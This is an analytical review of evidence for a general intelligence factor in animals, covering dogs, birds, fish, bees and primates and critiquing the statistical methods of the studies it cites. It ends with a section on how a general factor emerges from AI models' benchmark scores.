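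In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) looked for both levels in 129 pet dogs. They started with seven tasks, including finding food in a box, remembering where food was hidden and learning to make eye contact for a treat. They dropped two of these, following a pointing finger and watching a moving object, because dogs' scores on them weren't repeatable. They also left out one measure of flexibility because it didn't load on the common factor. The common factor then accounted for 30 per cent of the variance in the remaining five measures. Adjusting for age reduced this to 28 per cent.

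It makes sense to drop unreliable tasks, but dropping a measure because it doesn't fit the factor makes the factor look more general than it is. The five remaining measures formed two narrower factors, one for solving problems independently and one for learning, which correlated at 0.47. Bognár and colleagues concluded that a model with a general factor above these two fitted best. But with only two narrower factors, adding a general factor above them is another way of saying that they correlate.

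The dog study has unusually good evidence that the factor measures something stable. When dogs repeated the battery within six months, the agreement between their common factor scores was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.28 after more than two and a half years, though that figure is based on only 22 dogs. In a separate test of 59 dogs, those with higher scores needed fewer trials to learn which side of the room had food and to relearn it when the sides were swapped.

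Dogs with higher scores also explored an unfamiliar room more and showed more interest in a new toy. Bognár and colleagues took this as support for the factor, because in many species, more intelligent animals tend to explore more. But the result could equally mean that the factor partly measures energy or boldness. One of the five measures was how persistently a dog tried to get food out of a toy, and an eager dog would do well on that without being clever.

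### How the choice of tasks changes the result

The pigeon study shows how much the results can depend on one task. Flaim and Blaisdell gave 22 pigeons, aged between 1 and 18, touchscreen tasks that measured four abilities. The birds had to learn which picture of food went with which picture of an animal, switch between a blue and a yellow circle each time the rewarded colour changed, remember a colour for up to eight seconds, and peck a circle as quickly as possible when it lit up. The memory task gave two scores, one for how well a bird could tell the colours apart and one for how fast it forgot.

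An analysis of all five scores produced two components of similar size, and neither had positive loadings for every score. Without reaction time, the remaining scores all loaded positively on the first component, which Flaim and Blaisdell describe as similar to *g*. But two of these scores had a slightly negative correlation, and the score for learning the picture pairs barely loaded on the component.

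Flaim and Blaisdell left out reaction time because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move, and the older birds were slower. In people, researchers can separate the two, and decision time has the more consistent relationship with *g*. But the reaction time task was the one most like a task known to correlate with human *g*, so leaving it out weakens the comparison with humans.

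The magpie study raises a similar problem. An earlier study of the same population found a first component that accounted for 64.6 per cent of the variance in four tasks. In the 2024 study, which also used four tasks, the first component accounted for 41.4 per cent, and one task, watching a person hide food, hardly loaded on it. Blackburn and colleagues tentatively concluded that magpies have separate social and physical abilities, but they admit that one social task isn't enough to show this. None of the correlations between the tasks was statistically significant, so the physical factor isn't well established either.

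The table compares some of these results with the share that a first component would take if the tasks were completely unrelated. (The cleaner fish is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish.)

| Species | Animals | Scores analysed | First component (%) | If unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpies, earlier study | 46 | 4 | 64.6 | 25 |
| Magpies, 2024 | 36 | 4 | 41.4 | 25 |
| Pigeons, with reaction time | 22 | 5 | 36 | 20 |
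| Pigeons, without reaction time | 22 | 4 | 44–45 | 25 |
| Cleaner fish | 69 | 3 | 38.5 | 33.3 |

The last column applies to a very large sample. In small samples, some tasks will correlate by chance, which inflates the first component, so the real margins are smaller than they look. Blackburn and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling the magpies' scores 10,000 times. The average loading in the real data was 0.61, just above the range of 0.01 to 0.58 that contained 95 per cent of the shuffled results.

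### An average correlation of 0.185

Because individual studies are small, two groups of researchers have tried to combine them. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between pairs of tasks. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They described the support for general intelligence in animals as relatively weak.

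Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, drew a more favourable conclusion from much of the same data. They removed overlapping samples, added a study of guppies, and averaged the share of variance that the first factor accounted for in each species, rather than the correlations. The average across 12 species was about 30 per cent, and they concluded that general factors seem to be the rule among animals.

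Both figures can be right. The formula for a first component converts an average correlation of 0.185 into a share of the variance of 46 per cent with three tasks, 39 per cent with four, 35 per cent with five and 30 per cent with seven. If a typical battery has seven tasks, the 30 per cent is about what we should expect from Poirier and colleagues' weak correlations, so it is not further evidence for a general factor. The match is only rough, because the batteries differ in length and some of the shares are for common factors. At the human average correlation of 0.29, seven tasks would give 39 per cent.

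The 30 per cent also mostly reflects mice, which make up 1,144 of the 1,595 animals. The shares for the other species range from 17 per cent in dogs to 65 per cent in magpies, and some are based on very few animals, such as 11 spotted bowerbirds.

Woodley of Menie and colleagues object that unreliable tests weaken the correlations. If every task had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.37. The objection is reasonable, since animal tests probably are less reliable than IQ tests. But averaging shares of variance doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers calculate the shares from the same weak correlations. Correcting for unreliability would also strengthen correlations caused by hunger or boldness. Either one could produce the whole average correlation of 0.185 if it correlated with each task at only 0.43.

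The evidence supports a weak positive manifold in animals on average, as the main part of Chabris's law predicts, but it does not establish whether the pattern holds in every species.

### A general factor among unrelated tasks

The cleaner fish seemed to be an exception. Tests of 69 wild females revealed three components of similar size, and the fish that did better at judging numbers tended to do slightly worse at the other tasks. An exception would be valuable because a general factor found in every species might just reflect health. A sick or badly nourished animal does worse at everything. A healthy species with varied abilities and no general factor would count against that explanation.

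Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed the data and reported a general factor after all. They averaged each fish's ranks on the tasks and found that every task correlated positively with this average. The resulting factor accounted for 29.9 per cent of the variance in three tasks, or 19.3 per cent when they included a fourth.

This method would give positive loadings even for unrelated tasks, because each task is part of the average. Four unrelated tasks would each correlate with their average at 0.5, so the "factor" would account for 25 per cent of the variance. A loading could be negative only if a task's correlations with the other three added up to less than −1. The cleaner fish figures are lower than those for unrelated tasks. The loadings imply that the average correlation was slightly negative, about −0.05 for three tasks and −0.08 for four.

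Woodley of Menie and colleagues urge caution because their factor accounts for less variance than a single task. They also suggest that these fish may have varied unusually little in their ability to judge numbers, which would have hidden a correlation. That is possible, and larger samples could settle it. But the reanalysis provides no evidence of a general factor in cleaner fish, and its method is a poor test of Chabris's law because almost any species would pass.

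### The honeybee case

The boldest claim about a general factor in animals is that honeybees have one. It rests on data from *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* (Finke, Scheiner and colleagues, 2023). They trained free-flying bees to choose between two colours, one paired with sugar water and the other with bitter quinine. They then swapped the sugar water and quinine, so the bees had to reverse what they had learned. In a separate task, either of two colours brought a reward when it appeared alone, but the two together did not, so a bee had to treat the combination as different from its parts. Thirty-three bees did these tasks with colours, and another 22 did them with smells.

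| | Colours | Smells |
|---|---|---|
| First learning and reversal | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| First learning and combination | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Reversal and combination | 0.25 | 0.19 |

All the correlations were positive, but those between reversal and combination were not statistically significant. Finke and colleagues thought bees might specialise in different kinds of learning. They acknowledged that a general factor might account for a small part of the differences between bees, and that noise and small samples could have hidden it.

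Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues reanalysed the correlations and found one general factor for colours, which accounted for 46.8 per cent of the variance, and one for smells, which accounted for 52.3 per cent. They described this as the first potential demonstration of general ability in an invertebrate, and as support for Chabris's law. The effective samples were about 29 and 21 bees, because Finke and colleagues had scored reversal only for bees that learned the first association.

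Three tasks are too few for Spearman's check on whether one factor is the right model, but the loadings can still show a poor fit. For colours, the loading of first learning is the square root of 0.53 × 0.42 / 0.25, or 0.944, which is the figure Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues report. For smells, the same calculation gives 1.2. No loading can exceed 1 in this model, so the three correlations don't fit a single common factor. The software gave a loading of 0.997 instead.

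A loading of 0.997 makes the general factor almost identical to the score on the first task. It can't be a good estimate, because a short test of a bee's choices involves some luck, which alone would keep the true loading well below 1. The general factor's high share of variance is partly a result of this loading, since almost all of the first task's variance counts as general.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues also found "perfect congruence" between the factors for colours and smells. Their measure of congruence compares the patterns of loadings, and it is high for almost any two sets of positive loadings. For example, three equal loadings would score 0.95 against the loadings for colours. Different bees did the two sets of tasks, so congruence doesn't show that a bee that is good with colours is also good with smells. Finke and her colleagues had tested that directly in an earlier study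 and found no clear correlation.

The tasks are also not very diverse. First learning and reversal are two halves of one procedure, with the same colours and apparatus. All three tasks rewarded bees with sugar, and bees that respond more strongly to sugar generally learn better. Finke and colleagues kept only bees that returned to the apparatus quickly, which would have reduced but not removed differences in motivation. They argue that motivation can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made all the tasks correlate. This argument is weak, since the correlations they dismissed were also positive, and with 27 bees, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

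Finke and colleagues also had larger samples. They strapped 140 bees into small tubes and trained them to stick out their tongues at coloured lights, and trained another 89 the same way with smells. First learning correlated with the combination task at 0.18 for lights and 0.33 for smells, and reversal correlated with it at 0.18 and 0.15. Scoring each bee only as having learned or not probably weakened these correlations. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues couldn't have included these bees in the same analysis, because the scoring left no way to correlate first learning with reversal. The results still suggest the links between tasks are modest.

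Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that motivation or motor skills might explain the correlations, and they call for larger samples, more tasks and independent replication. For now, the bee data are compatible with a general factor, with two or more separate abilities, and with differences in how strongly sugar motivates individual bees.

### Generality within one kind of learning

Even a well-supported factor may be less general than its name suggests. Researchers trained pheasants on several visual discrimination tasks and found that a single factor explained 36 per cent of the variance. They called it *a* instead of *g* because all the tasks required the birds to associate a visual cue with a reward. More tasks of this kind would measure the shared skill better, just as ten vocabulary tests would measure vocabulary better than one, but they would not show that the skill extends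 to anything else.

*General cognitive performance declines with female age* makes the general criticism that tasks with different names in animal studies may rely on one mechanism, such as associative learning. The guppies in Woodley of Menie and colleagues' average, for example, did three learning tasks, and their first factor accounted for 57 per cent of the variance. The average also includes pheasants, although their factor came from colour discrimination.

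It is unclear how closely associative learning is related to human *g*. Flaim and Blaisdell cite a study in which children's ability to learn which picture came with a reward was unrelated to their IQ. Performance on harder versions, such as learning three words for each cue word, does correlate with *g*. In the honeybees, by contrast, the simplest task had the highest loading. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that a simple association may be harder for an animal that has never seen a touchscreen than for a child who has been to school. If so, the same task could measure different things in the two species.

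### What would make it the same as human g

Finding one factor in both mice and humans doesn't show that it has the same cause in each, since even human *g* has competing explanations. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues suggest that a bee's general factor might mostly reflect the overall quality of its nervous system. In an animal with few types of nerve cell, a harmful mutation or a virus could affect nearly everything at once. They think more complex animals may have a further source of general ability, which coordinates specialised skills to solve new problems. On this view, bees and people could have a general factor for largely different reasons.

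One way to test whether a general factor in animals resembles human *g* is to see whether it correlates with the same things. Working memory is the most promising example. Mice that do well on Matzel's battery also tend to do better on tests of working memory, as people with high *g* do. This is better evidence of similarity than the percentage of variance the factor explains, because it links the factor to a particular ability outside the battery. The evidence would be stronger if researchers found the link in several species and showed that it didn't depend on motivation.

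Animal *g* might also predict survival, since human *g* predicts health and longevity. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a link between cognitive performance and survival in wild rodents. An earlier study of the same species connected survival with reaction time and spatial memory. But these are specific abilities, and a good spatial memory could help a mouse find shelter whether or not it was part of a general factor. To support a general factor, researchers would have to show that it predicts survival better than the separate tasks do.

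Studies of other species show that this test is unreliable. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that, in a wild bird species, females with better general performance had lower fledging success. Evans, Smith and Raine (2017), in *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*, tested 85 worker bees in the laboratory and then followed them in the field. Fast learners collected food no faster than slow learners. These results don't show that the animals lacked general ability, because learning may have drawbacks and may bring no benefit in some environments. A positive link wouldn't establish general ability either, because healthy animals may both learn better and live longer.

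Brain experiments would be more informative. In people, tasks that depend on *g* tend to activate the frontal cortex. Researchers can't interfere with a healthy person's brain to see which scores fall, but they can do this in animals. In pigeons, a region called the nidopallium caudolaterale plays a similar role to the human prefrontal cortex, and its neurons remain active while a bird holds a colour in memory. Researchers could change this region's activity and retest the birds, an intervention that could reveal a common cause and that nobody has managed for human *g*. They would have to check that the birds were still equally hungry and could peck equally fast. They would also first need a battery on which pigeons show a clear general factor.

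## Ranking species by intelligence

To compare species instead of individual animals, researchers usually give each species one score per ability, such as an average, and then look for a general factor among those scores. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) calls this factor G instead of *g* because it comes from aggregates, not individuals.

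### Why g and G can exist separately

Suppose that four animals from each of two species take a memory test and a puzzle test:

| Animal | Species A, memory | Species A, puzzles | Species B, memory | Species B, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Within each species, the correlation between memory and puzzle scores is zero, so neither species has a *g*. But species B does better on both tests. If a third species averages 5 on both, the three species' averages correlate perfectly, and a factor analysis of species would find a very strong G. A researcher who pooled all eight animals in the table would get a correlation of 0.8, all of it due to the difference between A and B.

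Each species can also have a *g* without there being a G across species. In every species, the animals with good memories might also be good at puzzles, while one species is better on average at memory and another at puzzles.

This is possible because traits that vary between species may vary little within them. A chimpanzee's brain is about four times the size of a macaque's, and no two healthy adult macaques differ nearly that much. Brain size could therefore produce a G across species while contributing little to *g* within one. In the extreme case, Einstein's clones would outscore a group of less able clones on every test, though neither group would have a *g*.

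### Primates in the laboratory

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined decades of experiments on primates. They grouped the animals by genus, the level above species, and their data covered 24 genera and 30 experimental procedures of nine general kinds. Animals had to work food off a bent wire in one kind, choose which of several crossing strings was tied to food in another, and remember where food was hidden in a third.

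Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, so Deaner and colleagues ranked genera only against others that had done nearly the same procedure. They left out infants and animals raised in isolation. Their model gave each genus one number for overall ability, plus an adjustment for each kind of task at which it might be unusually good or bad. The method is rather like calculating Elo ratings, with each procedure treated as a small tournament.

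The single number correctly predicted 194 of the 229 comparisons between pairs of genera, or 85 per cent, and adding the adjustments for particular tasks didn't improve the predictions. Great apes did better than every other group, but gibbons, which are also apes, did no better than monkeys.

The 85 per cent slightly overstates the model's accuracy, since the model used the same comparisons to estimate the numbers. Deaner and colleagues also included only procedures in which at least some genera had differed, so their result doesn't show how often primates differ. Some rankings rest on very few animals. One memory experiment included one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla. But when Deaner and colleagues counted each animal only once, the model still predicted 89 per cent of the remaining comparisons.

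Studying a genus more shouldn't bias its score here, because extra experiments make an estimate more certain without raising it. But the model treated the genera as unrelated, which matters for any claim about evolution. If chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all do well because they inherited the same brain from one ancestor, their scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Counting reports of clever behaviour

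Few species have taken many laboratory tests. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, instead used records of primate behavior. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of innovation, learning from others, tool use and extracting hidden food. They took a fifth measure, deceiving other animals, from an existing collection. The data covered 62 species.

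All five measures correlated positively across species, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.74. The first component accounted for 65 per cent of the variance, compared with 20 per cent if the measures were unrelated. These correlations are much stronger than the average of 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found between tasks within species. But totals for a whole species combine many observations, which cancels out much of the luck that weakens correlations between individuals, so the difference doesn't show that G is a more powerful ability than *g*.

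Chimpanzees may have more reports of everything simply because more people watch them. Reader and colleagues therefore calculated how many reports to expect for a species given the number of articles published about it, and used only the difference between the actual and expected numbers. They also removed most reports that counted towards two measures, such as an innovative use of a tool, because these would have created a correlation by themselves.

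This corrects for how much people watch a species but not for what they expect to see. An observer may call the same behaviour deception in a chimpanzee and an accident in a lemur. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis without great apes and got equivalent results, which reduces this concern. But the records are very uneven. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys provided 96 per cent of the recorded cases of tool use in an earlier version of this database. Tool use also had the highest loading on G, so a few unusual kinds of primate may strongly influence the factor.

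Reader and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry using independent contrasts, a method that compares the differences that arose each time one lineage split into two, rather than the species' scores themselves. If the branch that gained more in tool use also tended to gain more in social learning, the two abilities probably evolved together. After this correction, the component still accounted for 53 per cent of the variance, though the loading for deception fell from 0.74 to 0.55.

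The best evidence that G isn't just a product of reporting is its correlation with Deaner and colleagues' laboratory scores, which was 0.6 across 18 genera and about 0.48 after the correction for ancestry. Field observers and laboratory researchers make different mistakes, so their results are unlikely to agree by accident. But the correlation is modest, and many species would change rank if we switched from one measure to the other.

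Reader and colleagues also concluded that high g scores evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes, so primates' scores don't form a single progression leading to humans. Apart from the apes, the major groups of primates didn't differ significantly in their average scores.

### A test that could hardly fail

Fernandes and colleagues analysed data on 69 species, but they took four of their five measures from Reader and colleagues and the fifth from the same collection of reports of deception, so their G is not independent confirmation. After correcting for the number of publications, they found a common factor that accounted for 61.7 per cent of the variance. Correcting for ancestry hardly changed the pattern of loadings. Unlike Reader and colleagues, they kept reports that counted towards several abilities, reasoning that a general ability ought to produce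 such cases. That is reasonable if a general ability exists, but it makes the data less useful for testing whether one does.

Their main claim is that species differ most in the abilities with the highest loadings on G. For every pair of species, they subtracted the lower-G species' score on each ability from the higher-G species' score, then averaged the differences for each ability. These averages correlated with the G loadings at 0.985. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised the correlation to 1.05, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

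But a high loading means that species with a high G tend to score well on that ability. The difference in scores between high-G and low-G species is therefore bound to be larger for abilities with higher loadings, unless those abilities vary much less than the others. We can check this by multiplying each loading by the ability's standard deviation, which gives 0.42 for deception and 0.87 for tool use, close to the average differences of 0.40 and 0.93 that Fernandes and colleagues report. The correlation of 0.985 mostly follows from what a loading is.

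Fernandes and colleagues also report that abilities with higher loadings evolved faster, which their method doesn't guarantee. Across all 69 species, the correlation between loadings and rates of evolution was 0.81. But the correlation has only five data points, one for each ability, and they calculated its statistical significance as if it had 69. With five, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant by the usual standard.

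### Self-control and brain size

Evan MacLean and colleagues avoided the problems of old records by organising new experiments for *The evolution of self-control* (2014). They gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, lemurs, dogs, elephants and birds. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then replaced it with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. In the other task, the experimenters hid food in the same container several times, then moved the food to another container while the animal watched. The animal had to resist searching the first container.

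Species with larger brains scored higher, after allowing for shared ancestry. Absolute brain size predicted the scores considerably better than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, but species that lived in larger groups did not.

Reader and colleagues found a less consistent relationship between G and brain size. G accounted for 55 per cent of the variation between species in the size of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer in mammals, but only 1 per cent of the variation in neocortex size relative to the rest of the brain. They consider the relative measure a poor one because other parts of the brain may have grown along with the neocortex.

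MacLean and colleagues' two tasks both require self-control, so their result is about that one ability and can't establish a general factor. The result also has exceptions. In a later experiment, ravens did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task, though their brains are a small fraction of the size.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail thought that nobody had shown any difference in intellect between non-human vertebrate species. He accepted that some species do better than others in experiments. But a fish may fail because it can't see the stimulus clearly, doesn't much want the reward or can't easily make the required movement. Until researchers rule out such explanations, he argued, they should assume that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent.

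In one procedure in Deaner and colleagues' data, macaques beat chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, but the experimenters had put the objects inside clear plastic bins, which later research found very distracting for some species. Extra practice can also make a species look more capable than it is. Some reviewers had concluded that black lemurs learn as well as most monkeys and apes, but the lemurs had generally had five to fifteen times as many trials on each problem.

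Deaner and colleagues reply that a bias in one experiment can't explain the same result in many different ones. If great apes also do better with wires, strings and hidden food, a distracting bin doesn't explain their advantage. This is a good answer to objections about a particular apparatus, but not to problems that all the experiments share. Nearly all required good eyesight and skilful hands. Lemurs and their relatives see less sharply than monkeys, which could explain some of their failures with crossing strings. Eyesight can't so easily explain why macaques did worse than apes, because macaques see about as well as apes.

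Macphail's position is also very hard to refute, because however many explanations researchers rule out, there could always be another. The position was useful as a demand for better experiments, but after enough of them, researchers need a reason to keep assuming that a chimpanzee and a lemur are equally intelligent.

### How an animal grew up

Even when the apparatus is fair, the animals tested may not be typical of their species. Thornton and Lukas, in *Individual variation in cognitive performance*, imagine aliens who test 20 random people in London during the 2012 Olympics, happen to pick the swimmer Michael Phelps, and conclude that humans evolved to live in water. Animal researchers often draw similar conclusions about a species from one exceptional individual.

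Thornton and Lukas collected results for individual animals of 42 species in four kinds of experiment. Animals that people had raised in a human-like environment did better than others in every kind except recognising themselves in a mirror. Previous experience of experiments often helped too. So if one laboratory tests hand-raised chimpanzees and another tests monkeys raised by their mothers, some of the difference in their results will come from the animals' upbringing.

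In two sets of results, on choosing suitable tools and on learning to solve physical puzzles, an animal's performance depended a good deal on which study it took part in and little on its species. Pigeons seemed excellent at recognising themselves in mirrors because their experimenters had trained them intensively. Among the 16 species with results from more than one kind of experiment, doing well in one kind didn't predict doing well in another.

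A difference in methods may explain why that last finding seems to contradict Deaner and colleagues, who compared genera only when they had been tested with matching procedures. Thornton and Lukas pooled studies with different designs, which could easily hide a real pattern. They accept that the primate results suggest a general difference between genera. Their evidence counts more against comparing scores from unrelated studies than against the existence of G.

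### Specialists and generalists

A single scale also leaves out abilities that evolved for one way of life. Some birds that store food have an exceptional memory for where they put it but aren't unusually good at anything else. Reader and colleagues didn't measure spatial memory, which they acknowledge might vary independently of their five measures. If it does, whether a food-storing bird ranks above a tool-using bird depends on how much weight we give each skill.

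*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) starts from the assumption that an animal's mind is only a collection of specialised abilities, which are fast and reliable. General intelligence needs more brain tissue, and an animal that relies on it has to learn slowly and may learn the wrong thing. An animal that could attend to anything and try anything might also starve before it found something useful. These disadvantages raise the question of why general intelligence would evolve at all.

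Burkart and colleagues argue that social learning makes exploration safer and more productive, a view they call the cultural intelligence approach. A young orangutan avoids unfamiliar things until it has seen its mother or another familiar animal handle them, so it explores objects that surviving adults have found worth handling. It still has to practise by itself, and learning from others probably uses much of the same mental machinery as learning alone. Natural selection for better social learning would then improve learning in general.

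They also point out that an automatic skill need not be innate. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. An observer who saw only how quickly the first group reached for a stick might mistake the skill for a specialised instinct.

The evolutionary argument explains how general intelligence could have evolved, but isn't much evidence that it did. G and the correlation between social learning and innovation both fit the theory. But as Deaner and colleagues acknowledge, species might also do well on everything because they evolved several separate abilities at the same time. They suggest testing this by seeing whether the same individuals do well on all tasks. This would tell us about *g*, but the two-species example shows that a general ability could differ between species and hardly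 vary within them.

Other researchers published 28 commentaries on the article. In the most direct challenge, *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) called general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". They argued that a pattern of variation in behaviour doesn't justify conclusions about the processes that produced it. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, questioned how the article used *g* and G and objected to ranking species by cognitive ability. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, objected that the article used "general intelligence" in several senses that aren't equivalent, so it was unclear what the cultural theory was supposed to explain. Among the more sympathetic commentaries, *Coexistence of general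 intelligence and specialized modules* (2017) agreed that animals can have both, and that the distinction between innate and learned automatic skills is essential.

Shuker and colleagues raise the same objection that Borsboom and others made about human *g*, and it is at least as strong here. Burkart and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They wrote that researchers must validate a statistical factor before treating it as general intelligence, for example by checking whether it predicts reasoning, and that they had done this much more with rodents than with primates or birds. But validation within a species supports an interpretation of that species' *g* without showing what G is.

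### Which comparisons are fair

Any ranking of species needs measurement invariance, and Reader and colleagues' counts almost certainly don't have it. Rooks use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, so a count of wild tool use would underrate what they can do. The usual checks for invariance can't be run on these data because they don't include scores for individual animals.

Those checks need many animals of each species and one set of tasks. Herrmann and colleagues came close when they tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. Burkart and colleagues describe how the children and chimpanzees did equally well on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks. The chimpanzees' abilities clustered differently from the children's, so the comparison seems to fail even the first check, for matching structure, and a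 total score would not mean the same thing for a child and a chimpanzee. The gap on the social tasks is also hard to interpret, because the chimpanzees were orphans living in sanctuaries. Thornton and Lukas note that chimpanzees raised among people have social skills that seem comparable to children's.

The fairest comparisons are between close relatives with similar senses and hands, on tasks where every animal first shows that it can do the basic version. In one experiment included by Deaner and colleagues, chimpanzees and macaques watched someone hide food in one container of each of eight pairs. After a delay, the chimpanzees chose correctly 87 per cent of the time and the macaques 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Poor eyesight or clumsy hands can't easily explain that difference. But only two animals of each species were tested, so the two chimpanzees could have been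 unusually clever for their species. With more animals, raised in similar conditions, this design could show that one species remembers hidden food better than another. It would be much harder to compare a raven fairly with a dog, since they differ in their senses, their bodies and the rewards they will work for.

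## The general factor in AI models

AI models are easier to compare than ravens and dogs, because they can all attempt the same questions. Developers and independent testers score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems, science exams or faulty programs to repair. The calculation Spearman used for schoolboys also works on a table with models in the rows and benchmarks in the columns. If one dimension accounts for much of the variation in the scores, it is an AI general factor.

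Like *g*, this factor describes how the members of a group differ, so it depends on which members the group includes. AI models are an unusual group because many are slightly altered copies of others, and some studies include models released six years apart.

### The first studies

Ryan Burnell and colleagues did the first analysis of this kind in 2023, with 29 language models and 27 tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The analysis produced three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). This three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with so few language models. Comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.51 and 0.43, so a general factor could have sat above all three, as *g* does in the human hierarchy.

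Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. All the correlations among the 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

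The 12 tests were not very varied. Nine of them used questions from one benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. Some of the others had over a thousand questions, which makes scores more reliable and so raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than is usual in people.

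Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. Correlations can't distinguish the two, because a model that had memorised more of everything would also do better on every test.

### Stronger correlations than in people

Studies of newer models and harder benchmarks have found a factor at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. One common factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

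Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 with complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 versions of models. A version is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. All the correlations between benchmarks were positive, and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the real table with random tables of the same size. The first component contained as much variance as 9.5 benchmarks, whereas in 95 per cent of the random tables it contained less than 1.8. The second contained 0.9, below the 1.6 needed to keep it. Zhu took the scores from Artificial Analysis, as did Haznitrama and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not independent.

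In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks, and among these the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a single factor also underlies 83 models' scores in six creative domains, and that this factor remains after controlling for fluid reasoning. This could mean that creativity is partly a separate ability. But the factor could also reflect a general ability that the measure of fluid reasoning captured only in part.

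Shares of variance depend on the number of tests, so the last column of the table gives the average correlation between tests. Ilić and Gignac reported their average correlation, and the others are estimates calculated from the shares of variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance (%) | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 (common factor) | 0.73 |
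| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75 (common factor) | 0.75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 (component) | 0.88 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79 (component) | 0.78 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82 (component) | 0.78 |

Carroll's human studies averaged 0.29, and the ones that Ilić and Gignac cite averaged 0.45 to 0.50.

### What a benchmark measures besides the factor

When a mathematics benchmark correlates with benchmarks in every other subject, it is hard to tell whether it measures mathematical ability. Kearns borrows two conditions from psychology. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should correlate with one another, and they should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores in other subjects, such as history. If only the first condition holds, a high score is evidence that a model does well on benchmarks in general, but not that it has a separate mathematical ability.

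Data from the research group Epoch AI meet the first condition and only just meet the second. The median rank correlation, which compares the order of the models rather than their exact scores, was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some pairs of benchmarks had only a handful of models in common, so individual correlations are rough estimates.

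Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify combining many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index draws on 39 benchmarks and predicts a model's score on each one well. The median correlation between the index and a benchmark is 0.90, though part of that is inevitable because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

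A principal component analysis of the same data gave a weaker result, with the first component explaining about half the variance. The benchmarks were unusually diverse and included video understanding and operating a computer. Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in the table with estimates based on similar models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the benchmarks.

The second component barely stood out from noise. Models with high scores on it were good at long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, relative to their general level. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness".

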